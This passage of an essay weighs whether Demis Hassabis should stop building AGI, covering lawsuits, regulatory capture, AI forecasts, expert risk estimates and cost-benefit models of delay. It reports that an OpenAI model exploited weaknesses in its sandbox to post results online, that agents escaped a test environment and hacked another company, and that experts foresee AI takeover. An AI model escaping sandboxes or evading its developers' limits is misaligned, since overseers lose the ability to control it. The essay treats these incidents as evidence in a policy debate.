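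The strength of that answer depends on how replaceable he is and how much influence he gains by staying. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 over a military contract, had to think about both. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he recalls judging that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers left, but that it might care about ten stars, or even one, such as Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. When Dean did leave that August, Pichai held several meetings to try to keep him. So people at the top are harder to replace than George was. But Dean left to launch an AI start-up, so he was still using his talent to develop AI, and Turner knew of no public evidence that he had left over the contract.

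Turner's account also casts doubt on how much Hassabis achieves by staying. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on military use and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. According to Turner, Google then signed a deal with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This is only his side, and he warns that readers cannot check what he writes about private conversations. But if he is right, having a safety-minded chief executive did not lead to a better contract on an issue Google's own staff had raised.

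Google has since replaced Hassabis. Fortune (2026) reported that his staff in London were shocked in August and wondered whether he would keep any real influence. But the company had a successor ready, and work on Gemini continued. This supports his belief that the work would continue without him. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if he had resigned in protest, because he handed over to a colleague he agreed to keep advising. If he had left on grounds of conscience, other researchers might have left too.

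Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that a careful builder is better than a careless one. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, it makes no difference to the victims whether George or his keener rival gets the job, and Hassabis gains nothing by winning. But no one would be saved if Hassabis alone quit, so they want governments to stop everybody. Clark reports in *Import AI 421* that MIRI researchers have also worked out which technical tools a halt or slowdown would need.

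Hassabis does not share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster. He thinks researchers can solve the technical problems if they have time, so nothing he has said commits him to Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion. An argument that his own warning obliges him to stop has to start from what he believes.

Hassabis's belief that AGI carries a "non-zero" chance of disaster gives him a reason not to help build it, though that reason could be outweighed if his taking part made AGI safe enough. It is up to him to show that it does. If someone else would build AGI anyway, his quitting might do little good, but that would not show that his work makes AGI safer.

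### Making the race respectable

A scientist with Hassabis's reputation may also do harm by example. If a cautious Nobel laureate thinks building AGI is acceptable, investors and young researchers may conclude that it is.

DeepMind's early history supports this. When it started in 2010, venture capitalists laughed at its ambitions, according to The Wire. Four years later, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's founders were bidding against one another to buy it. Google paid $650 million, although the company had not yet done anything of note, as Knowles wrote in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (2026). OpenAI followed in 2015. Hassabis did not cause all of this. Neural networks were also improving quickly in other laboratories, and investors would probably have noticed without DeepMind. But his company helped persuade billionaires that AGI was worth competing for.

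Investors no longer need his encouragement. Any influence his example had on the industry's course would have come mostly before 2015, and he could not undo it by leaving now. But he still provides reassurance. In *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, published in his Nonzero newsletter in January 2026, Robert Wright asked which of the leading AI bosses he would most trust with the planet's future, and his preliminary answer was Hassabis. A researcher with doubts about the race might likewise feel less uneasy about joining DeepMind than about joining a company whose founder seemed reckless.

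Two reviews of Mallaby's book about Hassabis raised doubts in spring 2026, but neither said he should stop. The Wire's reviewers wrote that Hassabis knew the peril and "built the machine anyway". He had told Mallaby that he would try to be in the room where decisions were made, which they called the best comfort available but "not much". Knowles, writing in *The Spectator* in April, was more bothered by the book's grand claims for AI, and pointed out that DeepMind was nowhere near unravelling the mysteries of physics.

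His example makes both the race to build AGI and the warning about it respectable. Sheremet cited his signature on the extinction statement, and PauseAI cited his answer at Davos to put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. The signature and the answer were more useful because he had strong commercial reasons to play down the danger.

Still, he would not necessarily lose his audience by leaving. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, and the hunger strikers in San Francisco were quoting him two years later. Hassabis would also still be a Nobel laureate. But Hinton's resignation did not visibly slow Google down.

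So the worry about respectability is now more about what Hassabis says than whether he leaves. If people take comfort from his presence, he can at least tell them that they shouldn't. He moved in that direction in July 2026, when, Semafor reported, he called for government oversight and potentially a mandated pause in frontier research. He wrote that the world was not giving itself "the time and space" to get AI right. That comes close to asking somebody to stop him, although the slowdown he proposed would begin only if tests of new models found major risks.

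### The lawsuit, and the price of candour

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026) in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

The groups say the companies are breaking a Californian law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five alleged violations: developing AGI or superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The groups also call this conduct a public nuisance, the legal term for an activity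 that harms the health or comfort of a whole community.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) devotes much of its opening to the companies' own warnings. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Against Google, it cites a DeepMind paper's claim that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". The complaint adds that no other industry is allowed to treat as inevitable the development of products that could kill everyone.

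That last point contradicts Hassabis's belief that somebody will build AGI regardless. An order from the court would also weaken his objection to stopping alone, because it would stop five of the leading American developers at once, though it would not bind laboratories in China.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). No court had ruled on it by the following day. In a separate case, Florida had already asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI, one of the defendants, from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards.

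The nonprofits use these quotations in a complaint against the companies for failing to stop. An executive who reads it could conclude that it is safer never to mention catastrophe. He could draw the same lesson from a September lawsuit in which paying subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally coordinating to slow AI down, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). If the companies' lawyers respond by telling everyone to keep quiet, the public will lose some of its best evidence about the danger, including papers like DeepMind's.

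This is a serious objection to punishing people for what they admit, but it does not free Hassabis from an obligation to stop, if he has one. Any such obligation comes from what he believes about the risk, and he would have it even if he had never told anyone. Companies also cannot keep entirely silent, because investors are entitled to know about serious risks. Anthropic's warning about insurance, for example, appeared in a document for investors. And if candour earned an exemption, executives could excuse themselves from stopping by occasionally calling the risk "non-zero".

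Courts and legislatures can avoid most of the problem by judging companies on what they build. The nonprofits' complaint partly does this already. It describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform. That incident would be just as alarming if Altman had never spoken about the end of the world. If the same rule applied to a laboratory whose chief had always called AI harmless, it would give Hassabis no reason to regret his warning.

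## The case that he warns too much

Other critics think Hassabis says too much about disaster. Some believe he treats a distant and doubtful danger as if it were close, while AI harms people in more ordinary ways. Some suspect the warnings are good for business. Others fear the warnings will lead governments to slow AI down, which would hurt people who need new treatments and countries trying to stay ahead of China. These complaints need separate answers, because Hassabis's motives don't determine whether his warnings are true or whether they do harm.

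### Whether AGI is close

Hassabis told *Wired* in 2025 that AGI could bring an age in which people "colonize the galaxy", and that this would begin in 2030. In *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, Wilkins (2025) took the remark as hype from an industry that sells itself with science fiction and vague terms. He put predictions of doom by 2027 in the same category. He also called AGI within a year "wildly far-fetched", though Hassabis had only given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five to ten years. Wilkins still had reason to scoff, because for people to start settling the galaxy in 2030, AGI would have to arrive early in that range and make settlement possible almost immediately.

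The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a more careful version of this view. They regard AI as a "normal technology", one that may be very powerful but changes society slowly, because people and institutions take years to adopt it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they told readers not to count the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 model as support for their thesis. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute it.

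Others have been blunter. David Sacks was President Trump's AI czar and now co-chairs his science and technology council. In September 2026, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had warned Washington against "science fiction" fears, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026).

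AI has improved faster than many experts expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

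These examples come from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world affairs, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they promised in six months usually took between six and 18. Some of the misses were large:

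| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd's own forecast) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | 23% (Todd's own forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
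| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI also does a growing share of AI research. In 2025 Hassabis thought an automated researcher that could contribute meaningfully was "a few years away". By late November 2026, Dario Amodei wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Such a rule would have little point unless models were already doing some of this work.

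Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering tally. By early September it had settled five well-known predictions, of which only one came true. The four misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site tracks only "the loudest public predictions", and five is a tiny sample. The two tallies are compatible, because the boldest executives can overestimate progress while most other people underestimate it by even more.

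The sceptics still have two good points about AGI. First, as Todd agrees, AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Second, solving famous problems does not meet Hassabis's own standard for AGI. In an interview, he was already "pretty sure" that AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize problem, but he wanted to know whether a system could think up problems that interesting, or arrive at general relativity from what Einstein knew in the 1900s (Perrigo 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

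His October 2026 forecast of AGI in two to three years may well be wrong, but the record no longer justifies dismissing it as hype, because people have, if anything, usually underestimated AI progress.

Fast progress does not make disaster likely, however, because AGI could arrive in 2028 and turn out to be easy to control. Hassabis told Perrigo that this was possible, and that some evidence suggested control might be a little easier than the worst pessimists thought. He still considered the risk significant.

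Companies' own test results are more relevant to the danger. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that advanced models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI also described an unreleased model that received conflicting instructions about where to post the result of an experiment. One instruction named GitHub, a public website for sharing code, but the model was running in a sandbox, a sealed test environment meant to keep it off the wider internet. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted the result (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026). The model was apparently trying to follow one of its instructions rather than seize power, and the incident was far from catastrophic. But it did get around a limit its makers had set, so loss of control is no longer purely speculative.

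### Whether disaster crowds out present harms

Even if AGI is close, talk of extinction could distract people from what AI is doing to them now. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has criticised the kind of all-purpose digital assistant that Google wants to build. To be useful, it would need access to almost everything in a person's life, and Google makes its money from targeted advertising. When Perrigo raised this in 2025, Hassabis said Whittaker was "right to point that out" and promised that people would have to opt in and that Google would keep their data encrypted and walled off. Perrigo replied that people already opt in to all kinds of tracking.

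In the same interview, Hassabis seemed to have given some social questions less thought than the technical ones. Perrigo asked how the wealth that AGI creates would reach people who had lost their jobs. Hassabis said he hadn't spent much time on this, "although probably I increasingly should", and that top economists ought to be working on it. He also defended Google's decision to drop the pledge it made when it bought DeepMind, that the laboratory's AI would never serve military purposes. Google now sells services that include DeepMind's AI to armed forces, a practice that does not require AGI and that people can object to today.

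His preferred remedy would not help much either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the regulation Hassabis, Altman and Amodei want is aimed at the few models powerful enough to cause catastrophic or strategic harm. An assistant could pass every test for bioweapons and hacking and still be very useful for surveillance.

But it is harder to show that his warnings have made anyone neglect surveillance or jobs. Attention to one danger need not reduce attention to others, and a government that learns to inspect AI models for one may find it easier to inspect them for the rest. Mass unemployment is also a poor example of a present harm, since large effects on employment had not appeared by October 2026. It is still a forecast, like the catastrophe Hassabis warns about. Surveillance and military use are better examples. It is fairer to complain that he says too little about them, which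 he could fix without saying less about catastrophe.

### What the companies might gain

Warnings can serve as advertising, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. They can also help companies achieve "regulatory capture", which means shaping the rules meant to restrain their industry so that the rules protect it instead.

Large companies can benefit even from rules that cost them money. If a safety certificate cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The large company might willingly pay that much if the rule drove the start-up out of the market.

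Sacks has made this charge against Anthropic for more than a year. In October 2025 he accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In September 2026 he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which set off new calls for regulation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). When Amodei published a plan on 30 November for compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and government power to block models, Sacks called it obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote that the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

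Hassabis's July 2026 essay, which proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models, met similar suspicion. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called it a "self-serving roadmap for an industry bent on racing to the AI horizon". Sacks at first thought the idea had merit. By late August he was calling it a "Trojan horse", because voluntary tests could become law and then shut out open models, which anyone can download and their makers cannot recall. But Hassabis had said openly in July that the tests might become compulsory.

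Unlike Sacks, Levy complains that a watchdog can go easy on the companies that fund it. Hassabis's model was FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Kahn reports that in its first year with the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", FINRA labelled none. A consulting firm that advises on investors' lawsuits counted at least 13 that it said deserved the label.

People on the left worry about regulatory capture too. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was a fool to say that AI needed no regulation, but he didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On this view, politicians can believe the warnings without letting the people who issue them write the law.

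Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the biggest companies and favour smaller ones. He wrote in August that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Kahn added that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

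Exemptions deal with most of the objection about fixed costs, but small and open models can be dangerous too, especially when users can remove their safeguards. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model close to the frontier. Even if every executive were sincere, exempting models like that would leave a large gap in safety, while covering them would make Sacks's fears for open models much more reasonable.

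### The subscribers' lawsuit

Another worry is that the companies could benefit from slowing down together. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development for safety, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed an antitrust suit against the companies in federal court in California, hoping to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

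According to the Associated Press, the subscribers argue that rivals break antitrust law when they agree to develop their products more slowly than competition would require, and that customers get less for their money. They trace the alleged agreement to July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption.

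The subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, takes the danger seriously. He said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. His clients accept a company slowing down on its own but object to companies privately agreeing to slow down together. This is awkward for Hassabis, who thinks stopping alone is useless and has put his hopes in stopping together. He could avoid this problem by working through governments, but in September Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption.

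The public statements show that the four men agreed on where the industry should go, but are not enough by themselves to establish that their companies made a deal. Still, a joint slowdown could save each company a lot of money while protecting its position, so willingness to join one is weak evidence of good faith.

### Telling sincerity from self-interest

Better evidence is a warning Hassabis gave in November 2022, when he had little to gain from it. ChatGPT would not come out for a few weeks, and his laboratory did not yet have a chatbot to sell. He told Perrigo, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," and compared some people in his field to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". He had also wanted a single, careful AGI project since DeepMind's early years. Gemini did not exist then, so he can't have invented these fears to market it.

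This does not rule out every selfish motive. Google had chatbot prototypes in 2022 and was nervous about releasing them, so it stood to gain if everyone else was cautious too. Talk of a powerful technology can also attract investors and recruits long before a product exists. But it is much easier to believe that Hassabis was worried all along than that he pretended to be for more than a decade.

What a company gives up is also evidence of how seriously it takes the risks. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. Two of them have slowed down somewhat without it. Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models hacked another company. These delays were short, but both companies gave something up.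 Google held back its flagship Gemini model in July, but reportedly because it performed poorly on coding tests. When Amodei published his plan in November, Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, which required no sacrifice from Google.

It is also doubtful that the warnings are good for business. Gavin Baker, an investor, complained in August that Amodei was feeding public hostility to AI, which has helped to turn people against new data centres. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the industry's leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability". But Anthropic's revenue grew more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026 while Amodei kept warning, so the warnings evidently did not put customers off.

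Sacks and Trump disagree about what regulation would do to the companies. Sacks says it would entrench them, while Trump says that strong regulation would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" and wonders why they ask for it. The effect depends on what the rules contain, so it is better to examine the rules than anyone's motives. The critics have interests too, since Huang's company sells more chips when AI spreads faster.

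### The cost of slowing down

Hassabis himself has made the strongest statement of the harm that delay would do. In 2025 he told Perrigo that AI might help to cure all diseases within ten years or so. He said he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something like AI was coming, and compared it to the cavalry. If he is right, each year of delay would leave people to die of diseases that AI could have cured.

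Any assessment of a pause should count those deaths, though how they weigh against a small chance of extinction depends partly on arithmetic. They are also as speculative as the disaster. Amodei conceded in August that AI companies had not yet delivered on their "big promises to benefit the world", and called this the most accurate criticism of them. A critic who dismisses catastrophe because it has not happened cannot then count cures that do not exist yet. Hassabis has also said that narrow systems like AlphaFold could have produced many of the benefits first, so slowing the most general models need not delay every cure.

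Others worry more about losing ground to foreign rivals. In January 2026 Sacks warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, Fortune (2026) reported. In August he predicted that a testing agency would leave models in "long queues" and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits. Chamath Palihapitiya, another investor, said that excessive rules would make foreign investment in the United States "go off of a cliff".

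Kahn replied that some of China's AI laws, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than America's. That shows Beijing is willing to regulate AI, but a labelling rule doesn't slow a lab down much, so it does little to address Sacks's worry about tests before release.

So far the warnings have caused little delay. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, while models kept getting more powerful. This objection is therefore mainly about what governments might do next, and it supports short, well-run tests more than silence about the danger.

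The argument about losing the AI race also conflicts with the claim that AGI is mostly hype, because a country would lose little by coming second in a race to build an ordinary product. Sacks does not think AI is ordinary. He wrote in August that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". If it is that powerful, people have good reason to ask what happens when it goes wrong, and he can't dismiss them all as panicking.

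## How much a "non-zero" chance of disaster should count

The expected deaths from a disaster are the number of people it would kill multiplied by the chance of it happening. If a disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of it means 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-two chance means 4 billion. Hassabis's "non-zero" applies to both chances. A government might leave the first risk to a small office of specialists, but the second would justify stopping almost anything.

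Other people use "non-zero" just as loosely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within ten years. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly backed one of those researchers and put the chance above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

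### Why Hassabis gives no figure

According to TeamDay, Hassabis refuses to give a percentage because nobody knows the odds. Geoffrey Hinton does give a figure, 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Insurers can calculate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but nobody has ever built an AGI, so there is no comparable record.

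But Hassabis does forecast other things that nobody knows, such as when AGI will arrive. Those forecasts are guesses too, yet they are useful because he attached dates to them, so readers can see that during 2026 he came to expect AGI sooner. Nobody can tell whether his estimate of the danger rose or fell over the same months.

Hassabis also can't avoid the question by declining to answer it, because anyone who justifies building AGI by its results must think either that the benefits outweigh the risk or that his own work reduces it. He could give a range and say how unsure he is. Even a range as wide as 1% to 20% would show that he neither dismisses the danger nor expects disaster.

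An executive has a practical reason not to give a number, because opponents can quote it in court, as the nonprofits suing the AI companies did with Dario Amodei's 25%. Hassabis gave a different reason.

### What other people estimate

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. The question had no deadline, and it also covered outcomes in which people survive under the permanent control of machines.

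The newest large set of forecasts comes from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what they thought of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts answered once for a world where AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and again for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. Their median estimates were:

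| Catastrophe happens by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Hassabis expects something close to the rapid scenario, so the right-hand column is the better comparison for him. These figures exclude a takeover that kills few people, which the 2023 question included, but they include disasters that most of humanity would survive. The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

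Individuals' estimates are mostly higher. Axios collected several of the estimates below, and the others come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

| Who | Date | What the estimate covers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
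| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | By 2025 | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | Reported September 2026 | "Doom", undefined | About 20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Reported September 2026 | "Doom", undefined | 99.99% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a joint slowdown | 70% |
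| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | By October 2026 | Extinction, no period given | About 50% |

Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, gives no percentage but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

These people are not a fair sample of the field, because researchers who think the risk is negligible rarely make news by saying so. Audiences are not a fair sample either. People at a public event at Harvard about the dangers of AI gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began, three times that of the researchers surveyed in 2023. The panel and the survey are better guides to what a typical expert thinks, though a typical expert may be wrong, and AI has improved a great deal since 2023.

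Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He warned of a "high risk" that AI would take over within three years. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would run the world, and that a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the American military. He thought many people would probably die, but did not predict that everyone would. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*.

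A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he admitted that few people share his view that laboratories should stop improving their algorithms for now.

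Both of Christiano's estimates depend on how fast the developers go. Most of the other estimates describe the danger but not how much waiting could reduce it.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose that p0 is the chance of disaster if AGI arrives on schedule, and p1 the chance if it arrives a year late. L is the loss if disaster happens, and C is the cost of waiting. The delay is better if:

(p0 − p1) × L > C

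As an illustration, suppose that 8 billion lives are at stake and that a year of extra safety work would cut the risk from 5% to 4%. That would save 80 million expected lives. If 30 million people died because cures arrived a year late, the delay would still save a net 50 million expected lives. To break even, the delay would have to cut the risk by 0.375 percentage points, which is 30 million divided by 8 billion.

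If the year's work instead cuts the risk only from 5% to 4.8%, the delay saves 16 million expected lives but loses 30 million, so it is better to go ahead. The initial risk was 5% in both cases, but the conclusion changed because the delay reduced that risk by less.

The starting risk still matters, because a delay can't remove more risk than there is. Under these assumptions, a year's delay could never be worthwhile if the total risk was below 0.375%. If safety work removes a fixed share of the risk each year, say a fifth, the starting risk has to be above about 1.9% for a year's delay to be worthwhile. The "non-zero" risk Hassabis describes could be above or below that figure.

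The number of lives lost by waiting is at least as uncertain. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is 62 million a year, so waiting would lose 30 million lives only if AGI prevented nearly half of all deaths as soon as it arrived. New treatments usually need long trials, and then years to reach most of the world. If AGI prevented only a tenth of deaths at first, the break-even point would fall to about 0.08 percentage points, and even the smaller safety gain would justify the wait.

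The assumed death toll also has to match the disaster whose risk was estimated. The expert panel was asked about disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity. If such a disaster killed just over 800 million people, a delay that led to 30 million deaths would have to lower the risk by about 3.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. People who multiply a p(doom) from such a survey by 8 billion may be overstating the stakes tenfold.

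Very few estimates exist of how far a delay would lower the risk. The gap between the panel's two scenarios, 2% and 10% by the end of the century, gives some indication, but a year's delay would not turn one scenario into the other. Hassabis has said that the technical problem is "very tractable" if researchers have "the time and space", which implies that more time would lower the risk a good deal. If he means it, his view favours a delay, provided that stopping one company would delay AGI at all.

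### What the sum leaves out

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. If 80 billion future people count as much as those alive now, the loss in the illustration is 11 times larger and the break-even point falls to about 0.03 percentage points. Some philosophers deny that never being born harms anyone, and on their view the original figure still applies.

Counting lives also leaves out that a cure only postpones death. Suppose each of the 30 million people who die during the delay would otherwise have lived another ten years. The delay then takes away 300 million years of life. Extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion years. The break-even point is then only about 0.09 percentage points, and the smaller safety gain, which was below the earlier break-even point, is well above this one. But if AGI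 would let people live for many centuries, someone who dies the year before it arrives loses those centuries too, and the break-even point returns to about 0.375 percentage points.

The sum also says nothing about whether the people at risk have agreed to it, which is what the argument from consent demands.

### How much risk wealth and longer lives could justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied a different version of the problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). In his first model, each year of running AI makes people 10% richer but also carries a small chance of killing everyone, and society has to decide when to switch it off.

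Jones starts from the trade-offs people already accept to stay alive. Economists value a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. If AI carries a 1% chance of extinction per year, the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. The gain is 10%, so continuing is worth the risk. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12%, and society should switch the AI off immediately. Jones calls both risks "completely made up", but a person who knew only that the danger was "non-zero" could not tell which case applied.

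Even if the risk is 1% a year, people should eventually stop running the AI, because as they grow richer their lives become more valuable to them and extra money matters less. How soon depends on their risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, they should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a higher level of risk aversion that economists commonly use, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

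Jones then considered a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or delivers its benefits. He calculated the highest risk worth taking:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Medium (2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| High (3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

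At medium or high risk aversion, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, since there is a limit to how much better off money can make anyone. But people who care a great deal about staying alive will take a large risk to double their life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which is what halving the death rate would do in the model.

Hassabis talks much more about curing disease than about wealth, so the columns with a lower death rate fit his case better. But he has also said that narrow systems like AlphaFold could have delivered many of the cures. Cures available without AGI should not count as a reason to risk building it, and the more of them there are, the closer the acceptable risk is to the figures for growth alone.

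Giving future people more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk of disaster. Assuming medium risk aversion and unlimited wealth, Jones found that it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

The model's main weakness for judging Hassabis is that society can only use the AI or do without it, with no option to wait. Jones acknowledges that it might be better to delay until the risk comes down. Tom Houlden added pauses in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024). In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. The corrected results showed that some pause was best in cases where the original had missed it. Jones has since studied how much society should spend on reducing the danger, in a paper he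 drew on for a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

Jones also points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, but many people feel that losing everybody is worse and would set the limits lower.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then pausing

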